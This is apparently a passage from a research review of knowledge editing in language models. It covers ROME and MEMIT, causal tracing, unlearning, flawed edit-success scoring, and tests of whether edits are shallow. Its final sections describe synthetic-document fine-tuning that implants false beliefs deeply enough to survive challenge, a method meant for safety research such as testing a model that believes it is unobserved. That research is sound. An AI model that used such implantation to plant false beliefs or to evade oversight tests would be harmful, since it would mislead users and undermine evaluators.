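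Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* that fits this explanation. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then converted the hidden state after each layer into a ranking of next words. In the original model, "South" reached the top of the ranking at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. The edit seems to force the new answer to the top early instead of replacing what the model would normally look up.

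Under this defence, tracing still describes the model, but we can no longer infer from it where to edit, as locate-then-edit methods originally did. Tracing results may also vary more than they should if they describe where a fact is stored. Benz and colleagues found that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. These are hand-picked cases from a software demonstration, but an editor that changes one layer per fact would have to choose among those layers.

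Tracing did help identify the last subject token as the place to edit. How well average tracing effects match edit success across layers depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers, where tracing effects had faded.

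A successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, then shifts those activations to make the model more truthful. With that method's simple shift, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible shift for each set of heads, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. Editing a single head worked as well as tuning the whole model for five of the 24, and none of those five had stood out beforehand.

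Truthfulness is not a single fact, so the result may not carry over completely. But ROME also uses gradient descent to search for a vector that produces the new answer, and a search that strong can probably succeed in many places in the model. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. This also limits what the Hase study can show about tracing, because tracing could correctly identify where a fact is stored and still fail to predict edit success.

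### Do facts have their own neurons?

The strongest version of the storage claim is the knowledge neuron thesis, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022. It holds that a fact sits in two to five neurons (single entries in the middle of a feed-forward block) and that switching them off suppresses the fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". By the thesis's own measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localized as facts, and they appeared in the same upper layers.

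So either the model stores grammar the way it stores facts, or the search finds something more general than knowledge. Niu and colleagues favour the second explanation. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. They conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of which words appear together.

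Switching the neurons off also had little effect on the final answer, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that neuron edits succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This is evidence against the neuron version of the thesis but not against ROME, which changed the answer in at least 96% of Niu and colleagues' own tests.

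They object that ROME ties the new answer to particular words. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL continue "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also found that the two sites in Meng and colleagues' tracing results, one in the middle layers and one near the output, disappeared for grammar and for many facts. Even so, they reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help us change it. They think researchers have looked at too small a part of the mechanism and should study attention and feed-forward blocks together.

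### Fine-tuning without a location

If the location of a fact matters so little, an editing method that doesn't locate it might work just as well. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, tested this on GPT-J with 10,000 CounterFact edits at once. They trained only on the words of the new answer. For each edit, they added 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front and 20 facts that should stay the same. The score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

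| Editor | Score | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.8 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| + training on the answer only | 54.3 | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| + prompts with random text | 63.7 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| + unedited facts | 86.5 | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Most of the gain comes from adding unedited facts to the training data, which nearly doubles specificity. Zhu and colleagues also mixed in unedited facts in 2020 but didn't solve the problem, so the amount and kind of data probably matter. The extra data may also inflate the result because it resembles the test, where CounterFact likewise puts irrelevant text before its rewordings.

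Fine-tuning scored lower than ROME on single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, with 83.1 against 89.2. After GPT-J was fine-tuned on the 10,000 edits, its score for text variety fell from 622 to 352, which suggests very repetitive writing. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training raised the variety score back to 609 but lowered the edit score to 84.8, just below MEMIT's.

The choice of layer still helped. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5, which MEMIT also edits, the score rose from 86.5 to 91.1. Part of this gain may come from their switch from small add-on matrices (LoRA) to training the weights directly, which by itself added 1.5 points on GPT-2 XL. Still, the result agrees with the Hase study, where success depended heavily on the layer edited and hardly at all on the fact's traced location. A good layer seems to work for most facts, and one can find it by trying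 a few layers.

### Localization for removing knowledge

Replacing an answer may be easier than removing the knowledge behind it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the kind of localization it performs. Tracing identifies the parts of a model that affect its output, and these tend to be the parts that turn stored information into an answer. Editing them can leave the information in place. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact.

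They used three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and a list of athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states, and picked the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. Then they fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 of the athletes a wrong sport, training the same number of weights as when they fine-tuned the layers picked by causal tracing.

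Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than edits elsewhere. In a more telling test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and then asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Classifiers could also still identify the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing.

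This does not contradict the erasure result of Hase and colleagues, who measured only how likely the old answer was, not whether it could return. But the relearning evidence is narrow. When Guo and colleagues edited every player of one sport, the old answers came back too easily for a useful comparison, and on CounterFact no old answers came back with any method.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give more reason to doubt that knowing where a fact is stored tells us where to edit. They wanted to remove knowledge from downloadable models so that an attacker could not restore it, and they tried four ways of locating the knowledge before editing. None clearly beat untargeted edits or edits at random sites.

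- In a model with 67 million weights, they split the weights into components and tried to delete those behind 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts intact and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts, even though they had tuned the method on these same facts.
- In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the components linked to film directors lowered accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it damaged related facts. An untargeted method removed about 0.70, though they did not check its side effects at that depth.
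- In Gemma-2-2B, edits to features linked to Harry Potter or Ireland resisted relearning, but so did several edits to random features.
- In the small model again, resetting the input vectors of named entities cut recall to 0.06. Copying in the vectors from a similar model brought it back to about 0.8, but those vectors carry facts of their own.

Several of these comparisons are inconclusive, and none used the lookup layers of Guo and colleagues, so their result for athletes still stands. Proud and Fram's results undermine the broader hope that locating knowledge first generally makes it easier to remove. They did find that unlearning was easier to control when it changed only one well-chosen layer. When they removed the ability to write Perl from Qwen3-8B, edits to layer 6 reached the target without too much other damage in all five runs, while edits to more layers did so in at most two of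 five. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

### If models don't localize facts, training might

There may be no single best site for facts. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained small add-on matrices in the early, middle, late or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared five kinds of learning. For the meaning of an invented word, training only the early layers worked almost as well as training all layers (97.2% against 99.7%). For invented facts, training reached 32.4% in the early layers, 52.1% in the late layers and 89.6% in all layers. In all five models tested, training the late layers also led to better application of new facts to new cases than training the early layers.

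This is nearly the opposite of MEMIT, which works best in fairly early layers. Among other differences, Ramnauth and Scassellati taught new facts instead of replacing old ones, and changed the weights in a different way. But if the best place to edit depends on the method or the task, it isn't simply the place where the model stores its facts. Ramnauth and Scassellati themselves warn against reading their results as evidence of separate modules.

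This suggests that knowing more precisely where finished models store facts may not be enough to make them more editable, because nothing in ordinary training keeps a fact in one place. The alternative is to choose the place during training. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did this with the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. It continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, but training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The models' general abilities barely changed. Existing unlearning methods mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient method applied to the right weights erased the details and resisted those attacks.

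The weights were scattered at random, so the location only had to be known, not natural or tidy. But Boglioni and colleagues tested deletion, not replacement, and knew in advance which details they would want to delete. Someone correcting a model usually doesn't know which facts will turn out to be wrong, so they would need a scheme that gives every fact a known place before training begins.

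## What do edit success scores measure?

Most of the edit success scores quoted so far lie between 95% and 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked edited models about the changed facts, and they answered correctly less than half of the time. Most of the gap between that result and the published scores came from the way editing papers score answers.

### Scoring one answer the usual way

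One test question is "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", with the target answer "April 1st". An edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This reply contradicts itself, but the usual scoring method would give it full marks. Four choices in that method make scores too high.

The test question repeats the edit request word for word, but a real user might put other text around it. Yang and colleagues imitate such surrounding text by putting the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question and a cue for the answer after it.

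A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, as Liu and colleagues explain, the experimenter instead appends the right answer to the question and reads the model's prediction at every position in a single pass, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. Suppose the right answer splits into "April", "1" and "st", and the model on its own would write "April 2nd". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token right and the second wrong, but its third prediction follows "April 1", where almost any model would continue with "st".

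*Truncation.* The comparison covers only as many tokens as the right answer has. In the real reply, everything after "April 1st" disappears.

The score is the share of tokens that match, so a wrong answer can get partial credit. The hypothetical "April 2nd" scores two thirds even though the date is wrong.

For a question $x$ and a right answer $y$ with $L$ tokens, the usual score is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) = y_j\Big]$$

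In ordinary generation, the model's own earlier tokens would replace $y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}$. Teacher forcing is sensible in training, where it keeps one early error from disrupting the rest of the sequence. In a test, it requires the right answer as an input, which a user who needs to ask the question doesn't have.

### Scoring the same edits as ordinary answers

To test editors on real mistakes, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing datasets, Natural Questions (which come from Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. A typical record pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer "Horacio Coppola". They tested each model only on the questions it had got wrong before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model.

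They ran six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, starting from a fresh copy of the model for every edit. The editors were MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and FT-M, a version of constrained fine-tuning that trains on every token of the answer. MEND did not work with Llama-3-8b. They scored every edited model twice, first in the usual way and then as in ordinary question answering. In the second procedure, an instruction precedes the question, and the model writes its own answer until it produces a stop signal such as a full stop or a line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the whole answer is correct. The figures are percentages averaged over all editors and models.

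| Dataset | Edit success, usual scoring | Edit success, question-answering scoring | Generalization, usual scoring | Generalization, question-answering scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

The new questions explain little of the fall, because scores on ZsRE drop almost as far as those on QAEdit. (The paper's abstract gives 38.5% for QAEdit, which is the average for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.)

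The averages also combine editors with very different results. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, all six editors score between 92.9% and 100% under the usual scoring, with WISE second and GRACE third. Under question-answering scoring, FT-M still leads with 61.1%, followed by ROME with 58.5% and MEMIT with 55.2%, while WISE drops to 21.6% and GRACE to 1.2%, the two lowest scores. Without GRACE and WISE, the average over all three models would be about 56% on QAEdit and 64% on ZsRE, which is still far below 96% but much higher than the headline figure.

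### Which choice matters most

Yang and colleagues then varied the four choices separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results form a sequence that starts with the usual scoring and replaces one choice per row. The figures are edit success in percent.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
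| + instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| + model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| + judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| + natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every editor except GRACE, scores fall most when the model is allowed to finish its answer. GRACE already fails when an instruction is put in front of the question, probably because the instruction moves the hidden state too far from GRACE's stored key. Yang and colleagues mainly attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE to wrong text that follows a right answer. Their controlled results support this for WISE, but most of GRACE's drop came from the change in prompt.

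The size of each effect depends on the other choices. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing does not lower FT-M's score and lowers ROME's by less than two points, because the edited models almost always produce the new answer when given the edit prompt. With the instruction, it lowers their scores by 13.7 and 7.9 points, respectively. An editor tested only on the edit prompt will therefore seem hardly affected by teacher forcing.

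### Is a run-on answer a failed edit?

Acceptance rates fell most in the runs without an instruction. When the judge saw only the part of each answer that matched the target's length, it accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers and 100% of FT-M's. When it saw the answers up to their natural end, those rates fell to 47.8% and 20.2%. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each answer began identically in both conditions, and the whole fall was due to text after the right answer.

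Some of that text is harmless. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name. Another, asked about India's upper house, gave the target answer, Mary Kom, and then kept writing about her boxing. The April Fools' reply is worse because its ending conflicts with its beginning. Yang and colleagues don't report how common each kind is. Their judging instructions list a correct answer repeated four times as an example of an incorrect one, so repetition alone was enough to fail an edit.

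This is reasonable for someone who wants to use the edited model, since a model that can't finish a sentence is not much use, but it doesn't distinguish failing to change the answer from failing to finish the sentence. The fourth row of the table separates these faults better, because the prompt includes an instruction, the model writes its own answer and the judge sees only the opening. In that row, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT score between 70% and 78%, which is probably the fairest estimate of how often they get this model to produce the new answer.

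Poor stopping may also be easier to fix than a fact that doesn't appear. These editors' objectives raise the probability of the answer's tokens but don't cover what should come next, so adding an end marker to the target might recover some of the lost points. The instruction already helps with stopping. It raises FT-M's score on complete answers from 20.2% to 52.8%, even though it lowers the score on truncated ones.

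These results are also limited to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the newest from 2024. Two of them, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, are base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants and so may be less likely to end an answer neatly. But chat training does not seem to solve the problem, since Llama-2-7b-chat did no better on average than the other two. A later editor, AlphaEdit, did better on an instruction-trained model. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to apply a sequence of ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge accepted 84.4% of the edited model's answers, compared with 34.0% for the unedited model.

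The reliability of an automatic judge depends on the model used. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) had people rate 200 answers from edited models and compared their ratings with automatic ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's verdicts matched the human ratings on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the dataset, while Mistral-7B-Instruct's matched on 63% to 76%. Yang and colleagues report that their judge matched human verdicts better than exact string matching did, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a fall of more than fifty points.

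A simpler method, searching the output for the target string, agreed with the human raters on 88% to 92% of answers. Pohl and colleagues found that its false positives start to increase when outputs are longer than about 30 tokens. For example, one model, prompted with "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The target was "Rome", so the mention of his birthplace counted as a success.

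### When the new answer only has to beat the old one

CounterFact's own criterion is even looser, since the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one and the model never has to write it. Earlier benchmarks often tested new answers to which the model already assigned high probability, so Meng and colleagues made their dataset harder by choosing false answers with low probability. The loose criterion offset some of that difficulty.

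Even a wrecked model can also pass such a comparison about half of the time. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored the same CounterFact edits with this comparison and with a stricter test, which requires the tokens of the new answer to be the model's top choices. Both scores were taken after 8,000 consecutive edits to Llama-3-8B. RLEdit and HiEdit are trained editors, and the figures are edit success in percent.

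| Editor | New answer likelier than old | New answer is the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2 | 0.3 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 |

AlphaEdit ranks first on the looser measure and third on the stricter one. The stricter measure favours HiEdit, the editor that the paper introduces, but that doesn't easily explain the fine-tuning result. The looser measure counts two thirds of fine-tuning's edits as successes, even though fine-tuning leaves the model less likely to produce the new answer than if it had not been edited.

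The stricter measure also has problems, particularly for specificity. The unedited model passes 89.8% of the neighbour tests under the comparison measure, but only 21.7% when the right answer has to be its top choice. Editing can't have caused these failures. They often occur because the model assigns a higher probability to a different continuation, such as a phrase that leads up to the answer. Requiring the top choice therefore makes sense mainly for the edited fact, which the editor has specifically trained the model to produce.

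### Rankings that depend on the test

Generous scoring would matter less if it raised every editor's score equally, because the best editor would still rank first. Pohl and colleagues checked whether it does by applying several scoring methods to the same edits. They compared MEMIT, fine-tuning with small add-on matrices (LoRA), an editor that puts all the new facts in the prompt, and one that retrieves the four most relevant facts for each question. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with 16 facts at a time and tested 2,048 examples from each dataset.

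On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT came first by the likelihood comparison, with 86.6% against 80.0% for retrieval. It came last when the answer's tokens had to be the model's top choices, with 31.2% against 39.1% for facts in the prompt. It came third of four when scored by a string search over 20 generated tokens. The pattern was the same on GPT-2 XL. One possible reason is that MEMIT balances completeness of the edit against side effects, so it can make the new answer more likely than the old one without making it the model's top choice. These scores combine all of CounterFact's test prompts, including those about neighbouring subjects, so they don't measure edit success alone.

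The number of edits made at once also changed which method scored best. On ZsRE with GPT-J, the add-on matrices did best for a single edit (76.3%), and putting the facts in the prompt did best for 64 (77.1%). At 2,048 edits, retrieval led with 74.6%, and facts in the prompt had dropped to 50.2% because most of them no longer fitted into the model's input. MEMIT was never first, but it stayed between 72.6% and 73.8% at every batch size. Pohl and colleagues had tuned the add-on matrices for batches of 16, which may partly explain why the matrices did worse in large batches. The researchers tested only two small, old models and call their study preliminary, but a reversal on even one standard dataset means that rankings should be reported with their scoring method and batch size.

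Teacher forcing can also hide differences between editors. In the ZsRE test by Gu and colleagues, AlphaEdit scored 96.2%, RLEdit 93.6% and UltraEdit 89.9% under teacher forcing, a spread of about six points. The judge's scores were 84.4%, 58.9% and 56.6%, a spread of nearly 28 points. The unedited model scored 45.7% under teacher forcing, so it reached about half of each editor's score without any edit.

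### What papers of 2026 do

Some recent papers have fully adopted question-answering scoring. *EtCon* (December 2025) lets the model write until it stops and has a stronger model judge the complete answer. It also prompts the model to reason step by step first, which gives the old fact more chances to reappear. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a judge that grades complete outputs from 0 to 5 and gives the lower grade in unclear cases.

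Other papers report scores both with and without teacher forcing. One is *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026), which says that existing studies still rely mostly on teacher forcing. After a long sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's success on facts from MQuAKE was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% without it. WISE fell from 47.9% to 19.3%, while the paper's own editor lost about eleven points.

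*HoReN* (2026) removes teacher forcing by having the model generate its own answer, but it still cuts that answer to the length of the target and gives credit for each matching token. In the controlled study, truncation was the more damaging of the two choices for most editors. An answer like "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" would still get full marks, because the evaluation ignores any text beyond the target's length.

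The likelihood comparison is also still used. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) uses it for CounterFact, and Wang and colleagues use it for HiEdit's main results and the stricter measure in a separate test. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, combine it with token matching under teacher forcing. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to the model OLMo-2, rewordings score 83% by likelihood comparison and 44% by token matching.

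One reason to keep the old methods is that judges are expensive, since every answer must be generated and then read by another paid model. Gu and colleagues also object that judges' scores are sensitive to the wording of their instructions. They add that most target answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, whereas common templates let the model write up to 512, so the scores may mostly reflect padding. But the extra text can also show that an edit failed. In one example from *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, the model gives the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from its original knowledge, and the judge scores the answer zero.

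## Does an edited model take in the new fact or only the new word?

Strict scoring can show that an edited model answers "English" when asked for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but not whether it has learned the fact. If it has, it should not answer "English" when asked which language is *not* her mother tongue, and it should judge the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" to be true. A model that has only learned to produce "English" after her name would pass the usual test but fail both of these.

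### The shortcut hypothesis

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that locate-then-edit methods mostly teach the model the new word rather than the new fact. It starts from attacks on image classifiers, where adding faint noise to a photo of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. The attacker searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the change that works has nothing to do with gibbons. Locate-then-edit methods do the same with weights instead of pixels. Their objective includes no cases where "English" would be wrong, so nothing forces the change to depend on the rest of the sentence.

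The analogy makes shortcuts plausible but doesn't show that they occur in model editing. The researchers tested for them by running nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. They made every edit in two versions, one with "is" and one with "is not", and tested each version with both kinds of prompt. The figures below, for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, give the percentage of prompts that the model completed with exactly the target word. When only one of the edit and the prompt contains "not", the target word is the wrong answer, so a lower score is better.

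| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, a model edited with MEMIT gives the new answer, such as "English", 98.2% of the time when it should, and still gives it 69.4% of the time when the prompt contains "is not". The other eight methods range from 66.9% to 76.7% on the same negated test, so the problem isn't specific to MEMIT.

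The last column is harder to interpret. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" was already true before the edit, and "English" could never be the only correct way to finish that sentence. If a model tends to ignore "not", the easiest way to make "English" likely there may be to make the model treat English as her mother tongue, and an edit that did so would have roughly satisfied the request.

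Wiki-Counterfact is a bigger problem for the hypothesis that edits simply link a subject to a word. If they did, the target should also appear after this dataset's negated prompts, but all nine methods produce it after only 4% to 8% of them. (The paper's discussion mistakenly describes the wrong-answer scores on this dataset as usually higher than on the others.) Edits are somewhat less successful on this dataset to begin with, but a fall from 77.5% to 6.2% is far too large for that to explain. The wording of the prompts or the type of answer must matter a great deal, but the paper doesn't investigate either.

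When the target only has to be more likely than the old answer, the scores on Wiki-Counterfact's negated prompts are 76% to 81%. So the new word is usually no longer the most likely completion, but it is still more likely than the old one. This is still a fault, because after a successful edit, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" should be completed with the old answer, "French", rather than the new one, "English".

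### What models do with "not" before any edit

The negation test has no control. The researchers don't report how often the *unedited* model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it does so about 70% of the time, the edited fact behaves like an ordinary one, and the problem is how the model handles negation.

Language models have long had trouble with negation. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes models that complete "A robin is not a" with "bird". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) show in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that the problem persists. They took questions that eight models had answered correctly, inserted a negation (as in "What is not the capital of Spain?"), and counted how often each model repeated its original answer. The rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B, with Claude Sonnet 5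 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%.

On the two factual datasets in that study, Llama 3.1-8B repeated its answer 57% and 87% of the time. MEMIT's 69.4% on the closely related Llama 3 falls between those figures. The comparison is rough, since one study used questions and the other used unfinished sentences, and they matched answers differently. Still, it greatly weakens the negation result. The test shows that edited models often give the target where it is wrong, but not that they hold edited facts more shallowly than facts from pretraining.

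Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The word "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". If the original answer has too much support, the weakening isn't enough to suppress it. Editing methods search for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible, so their edits may be unusually hard to suppress. An edited fact could then fail under negation because the new answer has too much support, even if the model stores the fact normally.

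*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives the shortcut hypothesis more direct support. It trained a single on-off mask over the weights that ROME and MEMIT change. Switching off the selected weights reversed 80% of the edits used to train the mask and over 70% of edits it had not been trained on. The mask worked by removing excess attention in the model's later layers. Applying it during editing cut edit success from 98% to 38%. Edits about unrelated facts therefore depend on a common mechanism that has little to do with the content of each fact. The old knowledge also seems to survive editing, since the edits can be undone without supplying the old answers.

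### Asking whether the new fact is true

For its second test, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* turned each edit into a statement without negation, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply only "True" or "False". On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT produced the target 93.4% of the time but judged the statement true only 37.3% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Llama-3-8B did better, at 98.2% and 64.6% with MEMIT and 95.6% and 76.5% with AlphaEdit.

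Some of the fall may come from how the researchers chose which answers to count. They left out statements the model judged true both before and after the edit, because those showed no change. But they kept statements it judged true before and false after, and counted them as failures. This rule can only lower the score, and the paper doesn't report how many statements it affected.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* also lacks a control here. It treats the two tasks as roughly equal in difficulty without measuring how often an unedited Qwen affirms true statements that it can complete correctly. A model that answers "False" too often would do badly on both edited and unedited facts, and this bias might explain part of the gap between Qwen and Llama. The extra instruction probably isn't the main cause, since adding one lowered MEMIT's performance only slightly in Yang and colleagues' tests.

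The true-or-false result is still stronger evidence than the negation result, partly because a different test supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues asked edited models both to write the right answer and to choose it from a list. They found many cases of what they call surface compliance, where a model writes the new answer when given no options but doesn't choose it from the list. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that edits consistently make models less certain when the meaning of the prompt varies slightly, even when standard scores look good.

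### Measuring how deeply a model holds a fact

Negation and fact-checking each test one consequence of having learned a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a broader set of tests for what they call belief depth, the degree to which a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in pretraining. "Belief" here refers to measurable behaviour and internal states, and implies nothing about what a model experiences. The researchers want to control what models believe for safety work, for example to see how a model acts when it believes it is unobserved.

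One of their false facts is that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested such facts in three ways.

- *Use in distant contexts.* The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. None of these tasks mentions the false fact.
- *Resistance to challenge.* The researchers tell the model that someone has trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also ask it to find errors in a text that contains the fact, and have a second model argue against it over four turns.
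- *Internal representation.* A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, has learned to separate true statements from false ones. The researchers check which side the implanted fact falls on.

One study compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was prompting, using the best of 20 persuasive system prompts written by another model. The second was weight editing with AlphaEdit. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented news articles, textbook pages and papers from a world where the fact is true. The study used 40,000 of these documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

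AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact, but the model didn't use it elsewhere. Prompted models did use the facts in distant contexts, but often abandoned them when challenged. Only the models trained on invented documents usually used the facts in distant contexts and also kept to them when challenged. They even defended the false facts in debate, citing details from the documents. Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference, and it changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

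The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Each fact came as a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to cut into single sentences with a subject and an object. That format suits a fact like Darrieux's mother tongue better than the margin of a Kansas referendum. Editing more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. The result shows that AlphaEdit can't implant a complicated story, but a model might absorb the Darrieux edit more fully than it absorbed these.

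### Which facts resist

Synthetic documents worked less well the more a fact contradicted what the model had already learned. Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four kinds. The last column of the table is for a stricter probe, trained on a mix of implanted and ordinary facts to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
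|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Detected none |
| Event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

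The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

The ordinary probe also classed facts supplied in a prompt as true, even though prompted models gave them up under pressure, so passing it is weak evidence of belief. Failing the stricter probe doesn't prove disbelief, because that probe reacted partly to how "normal" a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

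The variety of the documents seems to explain much of the method's success. A model trained on the same number of documents, all paraphrases of a single description, did about as well on direct questions but much worse in distant contexts. This fits a general version of the shortcut hypothesis, in which training on one kind of sentence teaches little beyond that kind of sentence. The need for variety also makes deep implantation far more expensive than an ordinary edit, at about 20 million tokens and $80 of generated text per fact.

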